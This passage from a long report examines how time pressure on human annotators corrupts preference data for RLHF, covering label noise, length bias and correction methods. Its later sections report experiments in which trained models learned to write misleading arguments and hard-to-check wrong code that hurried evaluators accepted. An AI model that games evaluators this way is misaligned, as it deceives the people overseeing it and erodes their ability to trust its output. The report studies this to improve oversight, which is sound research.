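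In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned 316 people to work either with timers throughout or without them. This time, people shown the AI's advice at the start overrelied on it significantly more under time pressure (p = 0.008). Among people with timers, they also overrelied more than those who had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. Average accuracy was similar across all the groups that received AI advice. Following the AI saves time and often gives the right answer, so an average can hide the extra mistakes people make when the AI is wrong.

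Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on AI and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. Still, these experiments provide better causal evidence for accepting a machine's suggestion than there is for any other shortcut. The percentages may not carry over to annotation, which differs from predicting exam results and treating aliens, but an annotator who sees a suggested label has much the same choice to make.

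### Asking a chatbot

Annotators can also turn to a language model on their own. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records, which can reveal pasted text, and a program that detects machine-written summaries. The study was small, covered one writing task, and took place within months of ChatGPT's release.

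Later estimates are similar. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up from the same research group, put the figure at about 30% when workers received no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to copy and paste reduced this by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero report that 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. These studies cover writing by crowdworkers and research participants, so they do not show how many annotators at vendors ask a chatbot which of two answers is better.

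A single piece of work can be just as good when the annotator uses a chatbot. In the follow-up study, summaries written with language models were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use language models, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords carrying essential information. Chatbot use does the most harm when the client is paying specifically for human judgement, such as which of two jokes is funnier.

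Workers paid per task may be tempted to use chatbots even when they have plenty of time, because those who finish faster with one earn more per hour. A strict time limit could add to the temptation. These studies show that people use chatbots for paid work, but none compared workers with different time limits, so they don't establish that time pressure is a cause.

Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, worked on Google's AI models. In a More Perfect Union interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, he said that raters who did not know something were told to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes and move on". He said the employer wanted as many data points as possible and did not want anyone to spend an hour on independent research. If he is right, this shortcut came more from the employer than from the raters. His account is strong evidence of a motive, but it comes from one person and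 does not establish how widely the instruction applied.

When raters use Gemini to check answers from Google's models, it may repeat the mistake they are trying to catch, because it may be the same model or one trained on similar data. A medical reference can also be wrong about a drug dose, but its error is unlikely to match the chatbot's. If Gemini repeats the mistake, the rater records the wrong answer as checked, and a colleague who follows the same instruction will probably agree.

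### Skipping slow tasks

Many annotators in the union survey skipped or escalated tasks for lack of time, and Salomons avoided reading and video tasks to protect his activity score. Skipping avoids a careless label, but it can change which items end up in the dataset.

Suppose a client sends out 1,000 items, of which 200 are hard. Annotators skip 5% of the easy items and half of the hard ones, and nobody else labels the skipped items. The client gets 760 easy labels and 100 hard ones, so the share of hard items falls from 20% to about 12%. If annotators are right on 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, skipping raises the overall accuracy in the quality report from 90% to 92%, even though the client has lost labels for half of the items on which a model probably needs the most help.

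Passing skipped items to other annotators avoids this loss only if someone has the time and knowledge to label them. If everyone has the same five-minute limit, the items may end up with whoever is most willing to guess. A developer can detect the problem by comparing the length and subject of skipped and labelled items, if the vendor records skips.

The evidence linking time pressure to skipping comes mainly from workers' reports. These reports are better evidence than finding short limits and frequent skipping at the same company, because the respondents gave the limits as their reason for skipping. An experiment that varied the time limits could confirm the link and show which items people avoid first.

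### The Gemini skip rule

Skipping is sensible when an annotator lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. Until late 2024, GlobalLogic raters working on Gemini had instructions to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise for it, for example in coding or mathematics. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which follows a TechCrunch investigation, quotes the rules that replaced these instructions. Raters were told not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise in the subject.

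Google's spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters give valuable feedback on style, format and other things besides content. She added that their ratings do not directly affect Google's algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google also argued that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

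That defence is reasonable if Google keeps the ratings for style and accuracy separate and uses the notes to filter them. A rater who knows no chemistry can still see that a table is unreadable. But if raters also have to give one overall score, they can give an answer a high score for its tone and layout without checking its facts. Google doesn't explain in either reply what it does with the notes.

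Raters can struggle to recognise the limits of their own knowledge when they judge medical answers. An evaluator on GlobalLogic projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a model's answer that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and called it "completely false". The answer may well have overstated the benefit, but a 2013 American Academy of Neurology guideline lists ginkgo extract as probably improving the condition. A rater would need time to find such a guideline and enough medical knowledge to understand how limited the evidence was.

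There is no evidence that time pressure led Google to change the rule, though Android Authority wrote that the change felt like lowering standards to process more data. Under the new rule, a rater who can no longer skip a specialised answer that would take too long to check has to find more time or rate it on what is easy to see.

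## How wrong labels pass into a trained model

A reward model learns from many annotators' choices, so the effect of a wrong label depends on the other labels. If the mistakes are random, correct labels on similar pairs mostly outweigh them, and the model learns the right preferences, but more weakly. If many annotators make the same mistake, the model learns it as a preference.

### How a reward model learns from choices

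Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, called its reward. The chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap *g*, which is the reward of A minus the reward of B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*)).

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, if annotators prefer A at a rate *p*, the gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

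*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to fit a reward model. The reward model starts as a copy of the chatbot model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each record, it scores the chosen and the rejected answer, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability *P* for the annotator's choice. The loss is −ln *P*, which is 0.22 when *P* is 80% and 1.61 when *P* is 20%. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss.

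Each adjustment is proportional to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives to the answer the annotator chose. If the model gives A an 80% chance, a label for A widens the gap between the two scores by 0.2 units and a label for B narrows it by 0.8. Four labels for A and one for B therefore balance, and the gap stays at 1.39. The calculation is the same whether the annotator who chose B misread the answers or sincerely preferred B.

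*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives examples of two pairs of summaries, each compared by 22 annotators. The annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair, which implies a gap of 0 between the summaries' reward scores. On the other pair they all chose the same summary, which no finite gap fits perfectly. In large-scale RLHF, however, annotators typically see each comparison only once, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). The reward model then has to estimate the strength of a preference from labels on similar pairs, so a wrong label also affects the scores of answers that its annotator never saw.

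### Random errors

Suppose that annotators would prefer A at a rate *p* if they were careful, but click on the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. A then wins when an annotator prefers it and clicks correctly, or prefers B and slips:

observed rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

The table shows what the reward model learns if *e* is 20%.

| True rate for A | Observed rate | True reward gap | Learned gap |
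|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A stays ahead of B in every row, as it would at any error rate below 50%. The learned gap shrinks most where the preference is clearest. At this error rate it can't exceed 1.39, even if one answer recommends a fatal dose and every careful annotator would reject it. Real annotators probably make fewer errors on such obvious pairs, so the effect may be smaller than the table shows.

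In the next stage of training, developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving far from its starting point. The same penalty holds it back more when the gap in reward between better and worse answers is smaller. Developers can weaken the penalty to compensate, but that does not restore the difference between a mild preference and a strong one.

Random errors also increase the amount of data needed. If a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, the preferred response's lead is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. For near-even pairs, the random scatter in the labels stays about the same, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². A 55% preference stands two standard errors above an even split after about 400 labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the observed rate is only 52.5%, and the same certainty takes about 1,600 labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably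 Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a whole model, under simplifying assumptions and with a training method that corrects for a known error rate.

By this measure, hurrying can sometimes yield more information per hour. The invented annotator from earlier mislabels 10% of pairs when spending nine minutes on each and 25% when spending five. The information per minute is proportional to (1 − 2*e*)² divided by the minutes per pair, which gives 0.64/9 = 0.071 for careful work and 0.25/5 = 0.050 for hurried work. Hurrying produces 80% more labels per hour, but the client learns about 30% less from them. If hurrying raised the error rate only to 15%, the client would learn more per hour from the hurried labels. At an error rate of about 20%, hurried and careful work would give the same information per hour.

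### Errors that annotators share

That calculation assumes that errors don't systematically favour one kind of answer. Suppose instead that annotators simply pick the longer answer in a share *x* of judgements, as someone with no time to check the facts might do, and choose the better answer in 80% of the rest.

If the better answer is the longer one, it wins 0.8(1 − *x*) + *x* of the time, or more than 80%. If it is the shorter one, it wins only 0.8(1 − *x*) of the time. This falls below 50% once *x* exceeds 37.5%, and the reward model then learns to prefer the longer, worse answer. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes this reversal more certain.

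An average accuracy figure can hide the reversal. In the table, the better answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs.

| Annotators | Correct when the better answer is longer | Correct when it is shorter | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Random slips on 13.3% of pairs | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Picking the longer answer in 40% of judgements | 88% | 48% | 72% |

A vendor that reports 72% accuracy could have either of the last two groups of annotators. A model trained on labels with random errors would still rank all the pairs correctly, given enough data, but one trained on the last group's labels would be wrong about every pair in which the better answer is shorter.

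The rates in the last row correspond to reward gaps of 1.99 and −0.08. A reward model could reproduce these gaps by giving an answer 0.96 points for being better and 1.04 for being longer. The chatbot can then raise its reward just by writing longer answers, which is usually easier than writing correct ones.

### Experiments that add wrong labels

Researchers measure the damage wrong labels do by adding them to preference data in known amounts. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries and chatbot dialogue. They treated the preferences of a reward model with 11 billion parameters as correct. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of answers, which the researchers labelled with error rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained the language model on these labels by direct preference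 optimization, which needs no separate reward model, and counted how often its new answers beat its old ones.

When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

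This pattern fits the formula for random error. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels cuts the information per label by less than half, but going from 35% to 45% cuts it by eight-ninths. Giving annotators less time would therefore do the most harm on tasks where they already make many mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite a report that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences disagree with the correct ones, so error rates on hard tasks may be fairly close to the range where further mistakes remove a large share of the remaining information.

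Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of labelling error and found that, at the same error rate, they did similar harm. In one kind, every pair was equally likely to be mislabelled. In the other two, mistakes were more common when the answers were close in quality. None of the three was biased towards a feature such as length, so the finding that the rate matters more than the type does not apply to mistakes that annotators share.

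Chowdhury and colleagues trained a language model to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of its 10,000 training preferences. A sentiment-detection program gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 when the labels were accurate. With the reversed labels, the average fell to 0.88 for direct preference optimization and 0.78 for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The reinforcement learning scores varied so widely that roughly a fifth of those reviews were probably negative, while the rest were as positive as before.

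Later experiments often use the same method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the labels on a fixed share of pairs, chosen at random. Random swapping makes experiments easy to compare, but hurried annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly across pairs. In the experiment with dog photographs, for example, short viewing times did the most harm when the dog was small in the frame. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a wrong label depend on the question and the two answers, and mentions distraction as one reason for annotators' mistakes.

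### Wrong labels already in the data

Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences published by Anthropic. They trained ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, even though they had seen the annotator's choice in training.

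The researchers then compared the human labels on a separate set of pairs with GPT-4's choices. The two matched on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models supported the human label most strongly, and on 16.4% of the 500 where they opposed it most strongly. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the training data whose labels had the least support did worse than chance, and reversing those labels made them considerably better.

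Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots with the resulting reward models. Reinforcement learning was more stable when the reward model had been trained with suspicious labels corrected or softened. GPT-4 rated these chatbots' answers to harmful requests clearly better than those of chatbots from standard training, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

This is good evidence that the dataset contains labels that harm training, but the method can misidentify them. The ten reward models learned from the same annotators, so if most annotators favoured long answers, a careful one who correctly chose a short answer would look mistaken, and reversing that label would strengthen the bias. GPT-4 may not reveal the problem if it also favours long answers.

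Estimates of how many labels are wrong also depend on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 125,334 of 321,600 pairs in HH-RLHF, or 39%, are mislabeled, well above the 25% that Wang and colleagues found suspicious. Neither figure separates hurried mistakes from sincere differences of opinion, because the records contain only which response the annotator chose.

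### Length bias in reward models

Researchers know more about length than about any other bias in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preferences, then used those models to train chatbots. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The last column shows how much of the increase in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length from before and after training.

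| Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human annotators (WebGPT) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Votes on a question-and-answer site (Stack) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| Machine-made conversations (RLCD) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

The human annotators chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of judgements, but the reward model's scores followed length closely, and the chatbot's answers more than doubled in length. Annotators could produce that 55.7% by automatically picking the longer answer in just 11% of judgements and choosing long and short answers equally often in the rest. Some may also have preferred the longer answer for good reasons.

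In another test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting chatbot beat the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a chatbot trained with the real reward model. The differences were similarly small on the other two datasets. The judges were AI models, which may favour longer answers, but length alone does not explain their choices. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, it won only 48% of the time.

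The researchers traced the bias toward longer answers to the way reward models learn, because length is an easier pattern to pick up than quality. On most training pairs, the reward models had little confidence in either answer. The pairs they were confident about mostly followed the rule that longer is better, and this rule usually caused their confident mistakes.

This suggests that random and shared errors could make each other worse. Random mistakes hide real differences in quality, leaving length as the clearest pattern in the data. That would explain why the human preferences produced the strongest link with length despite having the smallest imbalance. But Singhal and colleagues did not vary the error rate, and the three datasets differ in many other ways.

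*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics questions, where researchers can make a correct answer longer without making it wrong. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, but some of the best recent ones penalised them. Developers can therefore no longer assume that an uncorrected preference for length is the main problem. Other superficial features also influence reward models, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages as well as length.

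### Training methods that allow for errors

If a developer knows the error rate *e*, it can correct for random mistakes during training. Let *L* be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and *L*′ the loss if the label were reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues use

corrected loss = ((1 − *e*)*L* − *eL*′) / (1 − 2*e*),

which on average equals the loss on accurate labels. A more common method, label smoothing, uses (1 − *e*)*L* + *eL*′ instead. It keeps the model from becoming too confident in any one label, but it does not undo the shrinking of the reward gap. In the earlier example, a true preference of 80% appears as 68%. With *e* set to 20%, the corrected loss recovers the true gap of 1.39, while smoothing shrinks the learned gap further, from 0.75 to 0.44.

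The results for the film reviews with 40% reversed labels were as follows.

| Training method | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct preference optimization | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best in both cases, but the experiment was ideal for it because every label had the same chance of being wrong and the researchers knew that chance. They also tried it on Anthropic's preference data with *e* set to 10%. The corrected loss improved a seven-billion-parameter model's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for the ordinary loss.

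The correction can make the result less accurate if annotators share a bias. When 40% of judgements simply pick the longer answer, a better but shorter answer wins 48% of the time. A developer who mistakes this bias for random error and sets *e* to 20% gets a corrected preference of (0.48 − 0.20)/0.60 = 47%, which is slightly further from the truth than the original 48%.

Developers can also leave out doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues removed every pair whose label had less than an 80% chance of being right, which was more than half the data. The trained models still improved consistently when errors were concentrated on close pairs. Filtering did not help against completely random errors, because these are just as common on clear pairs. Very strict filtering left too little data. However, the researchers calculated these chances from the same model that defined the correct answers, and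 no developer has such a model for real preferences. Strengthening the usual safeguards against overfitting did not replace filtering and sometimes made results worse.

Some evidence from real labels supports filtering. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a chatbot performed better when its reward model had learned only from the more reliable pairs in HH-RLHF. Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this limited the damage when 25% or 35% of labels were wrong. But *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites a finding that such models often share systematic errors, and combining them cannot remove a bias they all have.

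Kaufmann and colleagues found that using annotators' response times to decide how much weight each label deserved did not improve a reward model. They studied text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers and treated a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, comparing each annotator's times only with that person's other times. Using the agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair did help, raising the score on an independent test by 3 points. The researchers suspect that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

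*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that response times worked better for choices between images. Under a strict time limit, though, a fast choice may mean only that the annotator was running out of time. Training that treats speed as a sign of strong preference would then give extra weight to the most hurried labels.

### Correcting for length

Developers can try to remove length bias from the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this on all three datasets. For the question-and-answer site, the correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, and the new chatbot's answers were 42% shorter than the ordinarily trained chatbot's but won 57% of comparisons against them. For the human preferences, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better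 than chance. For the machine-made conversations, the correlation hardly changed.

The near-chance result on the human preferences is the most worrying one for developers who buy hurried labels, because it suggests that the reward model learned little from that data except to rely on length. However, balancing also discards labels, so some of the drop may come from having fewer of them.

Another option is to account for length in the reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) treats the reward as the sum of a quality part and a part proportional to length. In the earlier example of annotators who follow length in 40% of judgements, removing the 1.04 points for length would leave the 0.96 points for quality and restore the right order. This works only if the two parts can be separated. If longer answers are better on some questions, the correction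 also removes points that reflect quality.

Some developers seem to have overcorrected for length. Some recent reward models penalize wordy but correct answers, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) links to the way developers balanced the training data by length. It also warns that correcting one bias can push the chatbot towards another. Simple corrections can also do too little. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) compared two common methods and found only limited reductions in length.

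All these methods depend on a feature that software can count. If hurried annotators overlook a wrong dose, the developer has no such feature to subtract, and only someone who checks the dose can find the error.

### From a time limit to a trained model

No public study appears to have given annotators different amounts of time, trained a model on each set of labels and compared the models. Experiments on time limits examine only the labels, while experiments on wrong labels use mistakes that researchers added themselves. Combining their results requires an assumption about what kinds of mistakes hurried annotators make. A small increase in random mistakes may do little harm, but if the mistakes are systematic, such as picking the longer answer, even data that looks accurate could teach a model the wrong preference.

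The experiment closest to a test of time limits, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), varied the form annotators used to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language. It trained models on the results and found that the collection method affected how well they performed. This makes an effect of time limits more plausible but does not indicate its size. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on data that included annotators' times, but the annotators had chosen their own pace.

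A developer could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning annotators a short or a long time allowance for the same pairs and training an identical model on each set of labels. If the two sets were the same size, the results would show how much hurrying reduces the value of each label. Hurried annotators would produce more labels in the same paid time, so comparing sets made in equal paid time would show whether the extra labels make up for the damage. The experiment would not be especially expensive, since two sets of 10,000 labels would cost about $26,000 at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated.

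## Models that look right to an evaluator in a hurry

The calculations so far covered how annotators' mistakes affect the reward model, assuming that the chatbot's answers stay fixed. But during training, the answers also change towards whatever earns approval. If a mistake takes five minutes to find and the evaluator has three, an answer containing it earns the same reward as a correct one. Training can therefore replace mistakes that evaluators notice with ones they miss.

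### How training favours mistakes that pass the check

Suppose that an evaluator approves or rejects each answer, and that training rewards approval, with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting point. The best balance between the two gives each answer

new probability = old probability × exp(*r*/*β*) / *Z*,

where *r* is 1 for an approved answer and 0 for a rejected one, *β* is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every approved answer becomes more likely by the same factor, whether or not it is correct.

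With a very weak penalty, rejected answers almost disappear. If the evaluator approves all correct answers, the share of correct answers then approaches *c*/(*c* + *m*), where *c* is the initial share of correct answers and *m* is the initial share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves. The table applies this formula to two invented questions.

| Question | Correct at first | Wrong and noticed | Wrong and missed | Correct after training | Wrong after training |
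|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easier | 50% | 45% | 5% | 91% | 9% |
| Harder | 1% | 94% | 5% | 17% | 83% |

On the harder question, training raises approval from 6% to 100% but correctness only to 17%. The evaluator is just as careful as before, but misjudges 83% of the answers after training, up from 5%. If more time let the evaluator catch four-fifths of the missed mistakes, half of the trained model's answers would be correct.

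A developer who measures annotators' accuracy before training can therefore overestimate how reliable the same annotators will be after it. Collecting new labels on the trained model's answers does not solve the problem if the annotators still have too little time to find the remaining mistakes.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They trained two models of about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write short programs. People then judged each model's output from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

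Each question came with two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write code to solve a problem. The researchers could check whether the model's output was actually correct, using an answer key for the questions and an average of 34 automatic tests for each program.

They used three rewards in training:

- A task-specific reward model for the questions imitated earlier human judgements of answers and arguments.
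- A general reward model for the questions learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.
- The programming reward checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

The researchers chose the programming reward because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

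For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to read the passage and argument and decide which answer was correct. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes, and could write tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did poorly in a practice phase, including some who blindly agreed with the model. The question evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had more reason to be careful than annotators paid a flat rate per item.

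The table gives the results for 250 questions and 250 programming problems. The last column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. The researchers calculated it only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
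|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more errors after training than they would have by tossing a coin. Some of these errors may have been doubts about correct answers, since the researchers counted "not sure" as disagreement with the model.

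Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people do not explain the results. The evaluators also did not make less effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and their average time per program rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, the model often supported a wrong answer with invented evidence that was irrelevant or nonsensical, and in some arguments it switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the invented or selectively quoted evidence seemed more relevant, and the arguments were more consistent, so an evaluator with three minutes could no longer reject them just for contradicting themselves.

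The trained programming model's incorrect programs were more complicated and less clearly divided into parts. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed four tests written by an evaluator, who was then completely confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

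### Whether the time limits were to blame

Every evaluator worked under a time limit before and after training, so the rise in errors came from the change in the answers. The experiment had no untimed group, so it cannot show how much of the rise would have remained with more time.

The study by Wen and colleagues does not show that hurried labels made the models misleading. They report that the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and that automatic tests supplied the programming reward. Only the general reward relied on labels that may have been hasty. These were votes from website users, and users of such sites often spend as little as a minute on a comparison. But false positives rose by about the same amount with the general reward (23.5 points) as with the task-specific one (24.1 points).

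Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. This supports the idea that a superficial check was part of the cause. Time pressure can make a check superficial, but people also write only two or three tests because they think that is enough.

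Some outside evidence suggests that the time limit made the questions harder to judge. The passages, from a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuALITY*, average about 3,900 words. Reading one in full takes more than 16 minutes at 238 words a minute, so Wen's evaluators had time to read less than a fifth of it. For comparison, the students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* took a median of 5.2 minutes to compare two much shorter texts.

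Pang and colleagues gave some annotators 45 seconds per question, and on half of the questions most of them chose the wrong answer. When other annotators had unlimited time, the majority answer was correct 93.5% of the time. The questions had four options and came with no argument from a model. The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary reading tasks, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried annotators got wrong. The gap still suggests that a person could have found most of the mistakes in Wen's experiment by reading the passage.

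The untimed annotators did not necessarily spend more time per question. They read a passage once and answered 20 questions about it in roughly 50 to 60 minutes, or no more than three minutes per question. Wen's evaluators also had three minutes per question, but the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the evaluators probably could not often reuse what they had read.

The missing experiment described earlier would train one model on hurried labels and another on unhurried ones. It could separate these effects if people with and without a time limit then judged both models' answers.

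### Criticism and reply

In their December 2025 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the result. They had planned to build on the experiment and found the problems while rerunning its code.

The most serious problems concern the questions. The reward models never received the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. Wen and colleagues' own list of training inputs confirms this. The model that wrote the answers saw only a short opening section of each passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these sections contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86–88% did not. The model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer and was not rewarded for finding it.

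The critics then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and instructed it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the decline, but the critics did not test them separately.

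In a published reply to critics, Wen and colleagues said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They explained that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article for every answer. This reasonably describes an extreme case, an annotator who never opens the source. Shortening the text for the model that writes the answers is harder to defend, because a developer whose annotators are in a hurry can still give that model the whole passage.

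The critique substantially weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect on the questions, but it does not overturn the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular trained models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would have spotted the remaining errors of the model that reached 72%. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to notice, as in the harder question in the table above.

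This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reward did measure part of what makes a program correct, and it resembled what evaluators did. The critics did not rerun this part of the experiment. Its main weakness is that only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

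### Correct solutions that are hard to check

A model's answers can become harder to check even if training never rewards the model for pleasing people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI on school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible.

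The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Before the model had this training, the contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. Afterwards, they judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. The evidence is fairly strong, because the researchers collected almost 16,000 judgements, assigned the solutions at random and limited each person to four hours to avoid fatigue. This study also had no untimed group, though extra time may not help much with a solution that makes no sense.

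Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for solutions that a much smaller model could check. Over several rounds, they trained the small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the larger model to write both correct solutions and convincing wrong ones. By the end, contractors could judge the larger model's honest solutions as well as they had before any training. The larger model also solved many more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model rewarded only for correctness. A developer that depends on quick human checks may therefore have to accept a somewhat less capable model.

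In a pilot study, the same training made the deliberately wrong solutions harder to detect. This result is uncertain because ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy.

### What more time can and cannot do

Slightly extending a very short time limit may achieve little. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people judged answers after seeing a text, with or without extracts and arguments. Some participants could not finish reading the arguments in 60 seconds, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the items in one round. Accuracy rose only slightly. They later tried 120 seconds, and longer limits helped most when people had the text alone. Reading everything would take many minutes, so this result is compatible with the large advantage of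 Pang's untimed readers.

People can also spend extra time confirming what they already believe. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked participants to check long answers from GPT-4 by researching them online. Participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. They knew the model was usually right, which gave them a reason to trust it when they found nothing decisive.

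In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage. Neither experiment compared short and long time limits, so they do not show that extra time is useless, but they suggest that it helps more if evaluators use it to look for evidence against the answer.

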